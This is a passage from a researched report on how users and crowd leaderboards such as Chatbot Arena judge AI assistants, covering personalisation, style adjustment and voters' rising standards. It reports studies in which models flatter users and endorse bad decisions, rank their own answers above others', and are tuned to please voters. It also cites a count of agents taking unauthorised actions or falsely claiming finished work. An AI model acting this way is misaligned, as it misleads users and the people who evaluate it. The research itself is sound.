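| Given a written description of this person | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Ratings ran from 0 to 100, and people choosing at random would have picked each version 25% of the time. About three quarters of the best version's advantage over the ordinary model came from training on everyone's ratings. Tailoring to the individual added only 1.5 points. Giving the model a written description, which is roughly how commercial assistants personalise their answers, made people like it less. Much of this drop was due to shorter answers, and a stronger model might use the description better.

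The participants' data was two years old and came from a few short conversations, so a year of daily use could produce a closer fit. But a user's feeling that "my" assistant is better because it knows them is not enough to show that it is. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues also found no significant effect of personalisation on closeness or perceived competence.

Some of what people experience as a good fit is flattery. The further training made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to responses with either trait. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.2 points higher. The increase was larger for specific, concrete answers, at 4.9 points, so participants also rewarded usefulness.

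### The old set-up and the new model

A set-up that a user has built around one model can make the next model seem to have a worse character. Suppose a writer has used a model for a year. It was gentle by default, so the writer added instructions to be blunt and never soften criticism. The company then releases a model that is blunter by default and takes instructions more literally. The writer rates how well each model criticises drafts, from 0 to 10, both in their own account and in a clean one. The ratings are invented.

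| | Writer's own set-up | Clean account |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| New model | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Most users would see only the left-hand column. The writer would report that the new model is harsh and that criticism has got worse by 1.5 points. In the clean account, the new model is better by 1.0. The writer's instructions raised the old model's rating by 2.0 and lowered the new one's by 0.5, so switching models cost 2.5 points of fit:

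$$6.5 - 8.0 = (7.0 - 6.0) + [(6.5 - 7.0) - (8.0 - 6.0)]$$

$$-1.5 = 1.0 - 2.5$$

The writer is right that the new model's criticism is harsh in this account. But both models were instructed to be harsh, and the old one never fully complied. The new model is blunter and more literal than the old one, but "it has turned hostile" is a poor description of that difference in character. If the new model had instead scored 6.5 and 4.5, which is 1.5 points worse in both columns, the instructions could not explain the drop.

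A clean account has the company's default settings, which may suit one model better than another. It is still useful because the writer's instructions can't affect the result.

In an experiment reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), researchers took prompts that people had written for the image generator DALL-E 2 and for its successor, DALL-E 3, and ran both sets on both models. A substantial part of the improvement DALL-E 3's users saw came from how they had rewritten their prompts, but those prompts brought no benefit on DALL-E 2. Someone who tries a new model with old prompts may therefore see only part of what it can do.

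### When fit is the right thing to judge

The writer might reply that clean accounts are irrelevant, because nobody writes novels in one and a model that suits other people better doesn't help someone it suits worse. For a person choosing a tool, this is largely correct. If the writer has a deadline on Friday and no time to change anything, the comparison that matters is 8.0 against 6.5, and the old model is the right choice.

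The reply is weaker if the writer has more time. Suppose the writer spends an afternoon deleting instructions that the new model doesn't need, and the model's rating rises to 8.5. The choice is between 8.0 now and 8.5 after an afternoon's work. Users who consider only how well a system fits them now will tend to stay with the one they have, because they have put a year of adjustments into it and none into the alternative.

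The reply fails when the report is meant for other people. A journalist's readers don't have the writer's instructions, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide for them. A developer deciding whether a model is too harsh needs to know whether it is harsh without being told to be.

It also fails when the fit consists of the assistant agreeing with the user. A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan needs to be told if the plan is bad. If the assistant has learned from its memory to approve of the user's ideas, the user may report an excellent fit because of that fault. The participants in PRISM-X were judging conversations they had just had, so they couldn't know whether the agreeable advice would turn out well.

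### When the system helps to write its own review

A language model is not a neutral judge of how it compares with its rivals, or of which of two pasted answers is better.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two AI names after each. In its public app, GPT-4o favoured itself over Gemini 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself over GPT 97% of the time. Through the API, where GPT-4o wasn't told which model it was, the preference disappeared. When the researchers told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. Pairing names with words is very different from judging quality, but the bias also appeared when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technologies. Since models in the public apps are generally told what they are, asking Claude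 inside the Claude app whether it is more honest than ChatGPT is a poor way to test the honesty of either.

Removing the names doesn't solve the problem when the model is comparing actual answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is 1.2 places.

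All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors haven't yet finished checking the answers, so a particular model could be right to rank its own higher. But they can't all be right, because the correct places for eight answers must average 4.5, and a bias of 1.22 implies that the models placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average.

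For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the rankings with the names visible. The bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names visible, so hiding them did not reduce it. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to features such as style, formatting and habits of reasoning. Those features remain when a user deletes the names before asking Claude to compare two answers.

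Using a system only to polish the wording is less risky, but it still changes the evidence. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI help made writers seem more confident, friendlier and more optimistic, and a little less angry. Perceived confidence rose by about 18 points out of 100 for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed least confident, and by under 3 for those who had already seemed confident. The paragraphs were about politics, but a similar change in a user report would leave readers unable to tell a firm observation from a hesitant one. Warning the writers about such distortions did not make them edit more.

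A system does not always write kindly about itself. Claude wrote the AMD group's complaint about Claude Code, and it was damning. But the group was already unhappy with the product, and a system that tends to agree with its user can be swayed toward criticism as well as praise. The counts in the complaint are safer to rely on than its explanations, because anyone with the session files can repeat them.

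## What blind crowd votes can and cannot correct

A long-term user's comparison of two systems could be checked against blind votes by strangers, who have no stake in either system and can't see which company made which. The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Hiding the names corrects for some of a long-term user's biases, but the strangers have their own biases.

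### From a prompt to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt. The site picks two models and shows their answers, labelled only A and B. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal don't count towards the ranking. Neither do votes in "Side by Side" mode, where visitors choose two named models, although the company keeps those for research.

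Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Each AI model has a single score, θ, and the chance that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

If A's score is 0.5 above B's, A should win 1/(1 + 0.607), or 62%, of their contests. If B is also 0.5 above C, then A is 1.0 above C and should beat it 73% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Arena chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. To handle ties, it counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

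### What hidden names remove

A voter who can't tell which answer is Claude's can't favour it because of Anthropic's reputation, out of loyalty or to justify paying for it. Blind voting easily removes these biases, which are the most obvious distortions in a long-term user's comparison when the models are named.

Blinding works only if the answers don't reveal which models wrote them. Huang and colleagues cite research in which an attacker could accurately identify the model behind an Arena answer, and so could vote for a favourite every time. Ordinary visitors don't try as hard as an attacker, but someone who has read Claude's prose every day for a year may know its habits well. Blinding is therefore probably weakest for the people whose loyalty it should neutralise. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that discards conversations in which the visitor tries to find out a model's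 identity, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of votes, and no filter can catch a voter who silently recognises the style.

Familiarity may affect votes even when people don't recognise the model. In March 2026 Arena began interrupting 10% of its ordinary one-model chats with a blind contest between two randomly chosen models. It found that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the one the person had been talking to. Perhaps people had grown used to that organisation's style during the chat, or had chosen its model because they already liked the style. Or perhaps a model continues more smoothly from text written by another model from the same organisation. Arena estimates this advantage and subtracts it, which is sensible for a ranking, but the advantage is interesting to anyone studying long-term users because it may reflect a preference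 for the familiar that hiding the names didn't remove.

The direct way to measure brand loyalty is to have people judge the same pair of answers, with the names shown to some of them at random and hidden from the rest. If A wins 50% of the blind votes and 58% of the named ones, showing the names raises its share by eight percentage points. Arena's blind votes and its named Side by Side votes can't be compared this way because visitors choose the models in Side by Side mode, so both the people and the prompts may differ from those in the blind contests.

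### Length, formatting and tone

Voters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still be swayed by its length and formatting. In August 2024, Arena's researchers asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, attributed this partly to voters' preference for long, heavily formatted answers. After an adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard prompts. In this case, the informal reports had pointed to a real problem with the crowd's ranking.

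The adjustment adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \gamma\,\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

where γ measures how much voters reward length. Dividing by the total means that 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a tiny one (0.02). Suppose γ is 0.9, an invented figure, and the two models are equally good. If A always writes twice as much as B, it gains 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.3 and wins 57% of the votes. The plain formula would credit those extra wins to A's quality, whereas the adjusted one credits them to length. Li and colleagues also included headings, bold text and lists, but length mattered most.

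They acknowledge that the method can overcorrect. A model that explains its reasoning on a hard problem may write a longer and better answer, and the adjustment could then take away credit it deserved.

In 2025 Arena extended the adjustment to emojis and tone, using a language model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

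Adjusting for tone helps someone who wants to know which model gives the best answers, but tone is part of what someone asking about character wants to know. The unadjusted ranking rewards warmth without showing how much of a model's score comes from it, and the adjusted ranking tries to remove warmth. Neither can confirm a user's report that one assistant has become colder than another. The tone labels Arena collected in the process would be better evidence.

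### Agreeable answers

Flattery is harder to adjust for than emojis. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on flattery with 1,604 people. In one, 804 participants read about a personal dispute in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and then read an AI answer that sided with either the narrator or the community. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

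In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Those who had used it to talk through a conflict from their own lives came away about one point out of seven more convinced that they were right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

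Brand names can't explain this result because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so hiding the names can't prevent it. Participants also didn't notice the flattery, and found the sycophantic and objective answers equally neutral, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026). One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know chatbots flatter. Evidently, knowing this doesn't help them much to recognize flattery in a particular answer.

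In 2026 Cheng and colleagues published a fuller version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI weakened the effect. Adjusting for tone would therefore miss much of the problem, because a model can endorse a bad decision in a neutral tone. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments, in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

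These experiments don't show how much flattery helps a model on Arena. Each participant in Cheng and colleagues' first two experiments saw only one kind of answer, whereas an Arena voter sees two answers together, which might make flattery easier to notice. Some of Surge AI's blind evaluators did mark GPT-4o down for sycophancy, though as a group they still slightly preferred it. Many Arena prompts also concern code or facts, which offer less opportunity to flatter the user's self-image.

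Long-term users have an advantage over voters in judging an assistant's advice because they may have had months to find out whether it was good, while voters decide within minutes, before anyone can know.

### Short tests and self-selected voters

The French government runs a blind arena called compar:IA to collect data in French. It opened in October 2024 and had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, who work on the site, are unusually frank about its limits in *compar:IA* (2026).

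Visitors may come to test the models rather than to get something done, so they write shorter, simpler prompts than they would in everyday use. The site may publish whatever they write, which discourages them from pasting in a contract or a patient's notes. Some may not read both answers before voting. A model may lose votes for being slow. A choice between two answers shows which is better, but not whether either is complete, safe or useful in the long run.

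The voters are mostly people interested in AI, or pupils and students whose teachers use the site in class. Science, technology and education make up 32% of the prompts. More votes from the same kinds of people won't make the sample more representative, and compar:IA's staff can't reweight the votes to match the population because the site asks for no account and collects no personal details such as age or occupation.

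Short contests can't reveal many of the problems long-term users complain about. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Arena voters also use a model without a long-term user's saved memories and instructions. Its developer may choose a system prompt for the contests, in which case voters aren't judging the bare model either.

One remedy is to collect votes from people who are using a model for something other than evaluating it. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, does this on its Showdown leaderboard, where users compare models between turns of ordinary conversations. *SEAL Showdown* reports that the version of GPT-5 made for conversation in ChatGPT shared first place, while the reasoning version, which thinks before it answers, ranked much lower. With an adjustment for style, the reasoning version came 14th at low effort,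 19th at medium and 21st at high. Someone who reports that "GPT-5" is pleasant or unpleasant to talk to could therefore be describing either version.

Scale AI then checked whether the everyday setting had caused GPT-5's low ranking. It asked people to write prompts specifically to test GPT-5 against 12 other models, and GPT-5 still lost most of its contests with 11 of them. GPT-5 faced each model in 55 to 84 contests, so the closer results could be luck, but it won only 25% to 35% of its contests against nine of the 12. Deliberate testing and ordinary use therefore gave similar results for GPT-5, though one model is too few to show that they usually do.

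Arena has since moved in the same direction. On 12 May 2026 it began counting votes from the contests that interrupt ordinary chats. These contests have longer and harder prompts, more coding and some earlier conversation, but they still differ greatly from a year of daily work with one assistant.

### What companies can do to the ranking

Voters choose between the models that companies submit, and companies can choose what to submit after seeing how voters react. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena of letting a few large companies do this on a scale others could not match. They found 27 private versions from Meta on the site in one month before Llama 4's release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, and that Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models while officially listing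 only 47 as retired.

Testing many versions can raise a score through luck and through selection. If Meta had submitted 27 identical versions, and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. If the versions differ in character, the company also learns which character Arena's voters like best, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage.

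Arena replied that any provider could test several versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the boost from luck was small. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also objected to the claim that training on Arena data produced a 112% gain, because the researchers had measured the gain on a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model. That objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a company with more of Arena's data can learn what this kind of test rewards.

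Another dispute was largely about which models count as open. Arena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%. The paper now reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%.

Both sides have conflicts of interest. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they disclose this. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

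Arena has the stronger argument about luck, provided the fresh votes do arrive. On selection, it replied that helping companies find their best models is a good thing. That depends on what "best" means, and Llama 4 is an awkward example. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that people could download. The customised version was also among the models that dropped when Arena adjusted for tone. Voters had judged a personality that Meta designed to please them, under a name that most users would associate with a different version.

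Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its rules as of 30 April 2026, follows some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Private scores go to the company, and Arena lists only models that are available to the public |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no fixed limit |
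| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with more contests for new and leading ones; the scoring corrects for this |
| Say which models have left the site | A public list |

A company can still try out many characters in private and release the most popular one. But since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. That month it also began removing the votes of people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

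### How little it takes to change first place

Huang and colleagues searched a set of 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest number whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They found that removing just two votes, or 0.003%, moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another.

Both were surprise defeats of the second-placed model, by models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote moves a score in proportion to how unexpected it is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss in an even contest, so two surprise results can outweigh several ordinary ones.

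This is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The two versions of GPT-4 must also have been nearly tied for two votes to reverse their order. On MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). The expert judges may be part of the reason, but the test also covers only six models, whose scores may be further apart.

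A narrow lead in crowd votes is no reason to reject the view of a user who prefers a lower-ranked model. Arena now shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position. If the ranges of the first- and fourth-ranked models overlap, a user who prefers the fourth may not be disagreeing with the crowd.

### Can one score stand for character?

A single score per model is a strong assumption, because it fixes the odds for every pair. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They estimated how lopsided the votes between related models were, compared with what the scores implied. A multiplier k stretches the gap between two scores:

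$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k\,(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

The value of k differed between kinds of pair, so one score per model is not enough to predict the votes. With unrelated models set at 1, k was 1.12 for models from the same company, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.37 for versions of the same model. At 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

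Based on how each did against other models, Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that when models are very similar, voters compare them on the few details that differ. Differences in taste among voters could also explain the gap, and the data can't separate these explanations.

Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. A single score works well enough for ranking models, but less well for the question long-term users raise most often, which is whether the new version is better than the old one. Direct votes between the two versions are a better guide. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points.

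A single score would not describe a system's character even if it predicted every contest perfectly. Suppose system A is more candid and system B is warmer. Suppose also that 60% of voters care mostly about warmth and choose B four times out of five, while the other 40% care mostly about candour and choose A four times out of five. B wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the votes and gets a score 0.24 higher. A system that was slightly better than A in every respect could get the same score. A reader couldn't distinguish these cases from the score, but could from a user's comment that B is "kinder but less straight with me", if the user is right.

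More votes of the same kind won't recover what the score leaves out. Asking voters separately about warmth, candour and deference would help, but the experiments on flattery suggest that people would still misjudge some of those traits. Counting what the systems do is safer, and Arena has begun to do this alongside its votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 it added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, and in October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work that they haven't. Such counts could show that a fond user is wrong to call an agent honest, which a preference vote can't do. They would still miss an assistant that politely tells its user, with no false attributions, that a bad business plan is a good one.

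## Why unchanged models come to be judged more harshly

In mid-2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazier" and "dumber". One developer quoted by Business Insider compared it to a Ferrari that had turned into an old pickup after a month. GPT-4 had in fact changed, but Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, denied that it had got dumber. In a post reproduced by Digital Trends (2023), he suggested that heavy users start noticing faults they used to miss. Willison (2023) also suspected that the novelty had worn off, but thought the bigger story might be that OpenAI published no notes on what it changed. Without such notes, users couldn't rule out a change in the model as the cause.

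### A model that did change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that runs once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
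| Answers opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answers questions that take several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-4's June code was more often correct, but the model had begun to wrap it in formatting marks that stopped it from running, so "dumber" is a poor summary of these results.

The result on prime numbers is also less dramatic than it looks. The first version of the study tested only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported a collapse from 97.6% to 2.4%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with non-primes that had no small factors. The March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost nothing prime, so both were mostly guessing. The 84% comes from the revised study, which added ordinary non-primes. If the March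 version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the non-primes right. About two thirds of the non-primes in the range tested are even or end in 5, so the March version may have done little more than check the last digit.

The change in how GPT-4 handled opinions was closer to a change of character. In March it would predict whether the United States would become less important in the world, but in June it replied that it had no personal opinions. Its refusals of sensitive questions also shrank from a paragraph of explanation to one line. A user who complained that GPT-4 had become evasive and curt would have been right about the June version.

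But that version may not explain all the complaints. In July, AI as Normal Technology dated them to "the last couple of months", so some people may have been unhappy before that version came out. Models still change without being renamed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 that was repeated two months later, when the model had the same name. In the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

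### The same models, judged for fifteen months

Testing the other explanation requires models that stay the same and judges who don't know which model they are judging. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses records from Chatbot Arena that meet both conditions. Voters there choose between answers from two unnamed models or say that both are bad. The paper analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of frozen models, which do not change after release. Some were dated versions such as gpt-4-0314, and others were models whose weights anyone can download.

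Their model of a vote has three quantities. The voter sees answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has a standard, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both answers if the better one falls short:

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Otherwise the voter picks the better answer. Standard drift is a change over time in how good an answer must be for a judge to accept it, which here means a change in r.

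Suppose that in six contests the answers from models A and B are worth 8 and 6, 5 and 7, 7 and 4, 5 and 3, 3 and 5, and 5 and 4. A voter who rejects answers worth less than 4 accepts at least one answer in every contest and prefers A in four of the six. A year later, the same voter rejects answers worth less than 6. They now reject both answers in the last three contests and prefer A in two of the first three. The voter is much less satisfied, yet A still wins two thirds of the contests that have a winner. A's share depends on which contests drop out. If B had originally won the last three, A's share would have risen from one third to two thirds.

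The real votes followed much the same pattern. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters chose a winner less often, while ties stayed about as common.

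Over seven months of 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. It could have changed by up to 1.9 points in either direction within the margin of error, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level. That drop may mean little, because few people were voting then and on a small set of early models, but the evidence for a stable ranking comes from 2024.

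The 1.71 points a month may also overstate the long-run pace, because 92% of the votes came in 2024, when the rise was fastest. In the researchers' month-by-month estimates, August 2024 is about 17.8 points above May 2023, an average rise of about 1.2 points a month. Pairs that voters judged over at least six months rose by 1.10 points a month.

Across the whole site, new models improved about as fast as voters became harsher. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of votes rejecting both answers rose slightly, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

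### Harder questions or harder judges?

Votes on an unchanged pair of models could become harsher even if no voter's standards changed. People might ask harder questions, Arena might redesign its page or run the models differently, or tougher voters might join. Chen, Zheng and Zhu re-estimated the trend in ways meant to rule out these explanations.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month, in points |
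|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same pair, allowing for the prompt's language, type and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Pairs whose answers kept a steady length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
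| Each voter's first recorded vote, by date of arrival | 1.25 |

Interface changes are the easiest explanation to rule out. Arena changed the page 56 times, 11 of them substantially. If a redesign had made the "both are bad" button more tempting, rejections should have jumped that day. The average jump at the major changes, up or down, was 1.6 points, the same as at 36 dates when little had changed. Only two of the jumps were statistically significant, and both were downward.

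The possibility that users began asking harder questions is more difficult to rule out, because the records contain no prompt text. They include only features such as the prompt's language, its length and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned. A request for a short poem in 2023 and one for a sonnet in the style of Donne in 2024 could look much the same in that data. By one standard calculation, prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes to account for the whole rise, whereas the recorded features explain 2%. This counts against harder questions as the full explanation only if the recorded features are a reasonable guide to the missing ones. The test that comes closest to holding the question fixed uses prompts that many people submitted. It gives a similar rise of 1.61 points a month, but with so few votes that the true figure could be zero.

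There is also some evidence that conditions changed. Only eight of the 40 frozen models checked for answer length passed as stable. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew by 5.9% a month although its weights were fixed, so either people were asking it for different things or the site was running it with different settings. When both models in a pair had passed the check, the rise was 1.16 points a month, about a third less than the headline figure. Rising standards probably explain most of the trend, since it also appears on easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages, but harder questions may well explain some of it.

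The "same voter" results have a different weakness, which is that Arena's records identify voters by network address. Everyone in a university library might count as one voter, and someone who votes at home and at work might count as two. A voter who seems to have become harsher could be two people on the same network, the second harsher than the first. The most impressive figure, 2.30 points for the same voter on the same pair, comes from only 1,292 addresses. Shared networks may be especially common among those addresses, because networks with many users produce more repeat votes.

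Later newcomers were harsher too. People casting their first recorded vote in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than those casting theirs in May 2023. Voting on Arena can't have raised their standards, unless they had voted before from another address. They may have already used better AI elsewhere, or enthusiasts may have joined first and sceptics later.

### Why a standard might rise

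Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the trend with the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge a thing against a reference level formed by similar things they have experienced. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* describes this level as a weighted geometric mean in which recent experiences count for more.

Suppose the assistants someone has used are worth 4 on average, and a new one worth 9 gets 30% of the weight. The reference level rises from 4 to

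$$4^{0.7} \times 9^{0.3} \approx 5.1$$

An assistant with a quality of 5 used to be above the reference level and is now slightly below it, although the assistant has not changed. These numbers are invented. Helson's formula was used for physical magnitudes such as duration, so it may not apply as well to the quality of an answer.

The theory predicts that a judge's standard will follow the whole field, not just the system being judged. That fits both the newcomers and the slow rise in harshness. An average over months of experience should barely move after one encounter, and voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on their next vote. The arrival of new top-rated models had mixed effects. Rejections rose by 5.0 points around GPT-4o's arrival in May 2024 but fell by 1.3 points around GPT-4 Turbo's in April.

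But these results would also fit any other gradual change. Nobody recorded which AI systems the voters had used outside Arena, and the average quality of Arena's models rose almost exactly in step with time, so the study can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months. It also can't distinguish higher standards from closer scrutiny, because Welinder's heavy users, who notice more faults in the same answers, would cast the same votes as people who notice the same faults and mind them more.

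Slow adaptation doesn't explain the jump on 7 August 2024 well, when rejections on frozen pairs rose by 8.7 points as daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. Standards are unlikely to rise that much overnight, so an influx of new voters is a better guess. Excluding the last week of data, which includes this jump, reduces the overall trend to 1.56 points a month.

Arena's later figures show that rejections fell. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) reports on contests between the top 25 models of each period. Voters rejected both answers 17–20% of the time before reasoning models appeared, about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and about 9% most recently. The models changed from period to period, so voters' standards may still have risen, but the fall shows that the models improved faster. Gostev thinks expectations and prompts have both continued to shift.

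### What this does to a long-term user's verdict

Familiarity and attachment tend to raise a user's rating of an assistant, while experience of better systems lowers it, and the balance depends on the person. Suppose three people rate the same unchanged assistant, which deserves a 7. The first is attached to it and has tried few others. Attachment adds 1.0 and a slightly higher standard subtracts 0.3, so the rating is 7.7. The second is indifferent to it and tests every new release, so a higher standard subtracts 1.2 and the rating is 5.8. The third is as attached as the first but also tests every new release, so the rating gains 1.0 and loses 1.2, which makes it 6.8.

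No fixed correction works for all three users. Subtracting 0.7 from every long-term user's rating would fix the first user's rating, but it would push the second's down to 5.1 and make the third's, which is nearly accurate, worse. Correcting by length of use would also be wrong, since all three might have used the assistant for exactly a year. What else they used during that year matters more, but user reports seldom mention it.

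When users choose between two answers side by side, their standard no longer affects the result, though attachment still does. Older psychological research also favours direct comparison. Stewart, Brown and Chater note in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* that people are surprisingly poor at identifying single stimuli, such as tones, that they can easily tell apart when comparing them.

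Comparing a system with a remembered one is much riskier. In *The effect of categories on relative encoding biases in memory-based judgments*, Sharif and Oppenheimer (2021) argue that people tend to remember where something ranked rather than how good it was, and fail to update that memory when the alternatives change. Three earlier studies, reported in *The Effect of Relative Encoding on Memory-Based Judgments*, also found that people relied on something's original rank.

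A user might remember their favourite assistant from 2023 as the best because it had a quality score of 6 when its rivals had 3, 4 and 5. The same user might think of their 2026 assistant as mediocre because it scores 8 when its rivals score 8, 9 and 9. Asked which was better, they may well name the old one, even though they could score it lower than the new one if someone showed them its actual answers. A user can therefore be sincere in saying "It used to be better" and still be wrong.

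### Re-anchoring old ratings

If standards drift by about the same amount for every model, researchers can measure the drift on models that haven't changed and subtract it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated how much harsher votes had become each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted that amount from the votes on the model's own pairs.

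Before the adjustment, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, with rejections rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points. Rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

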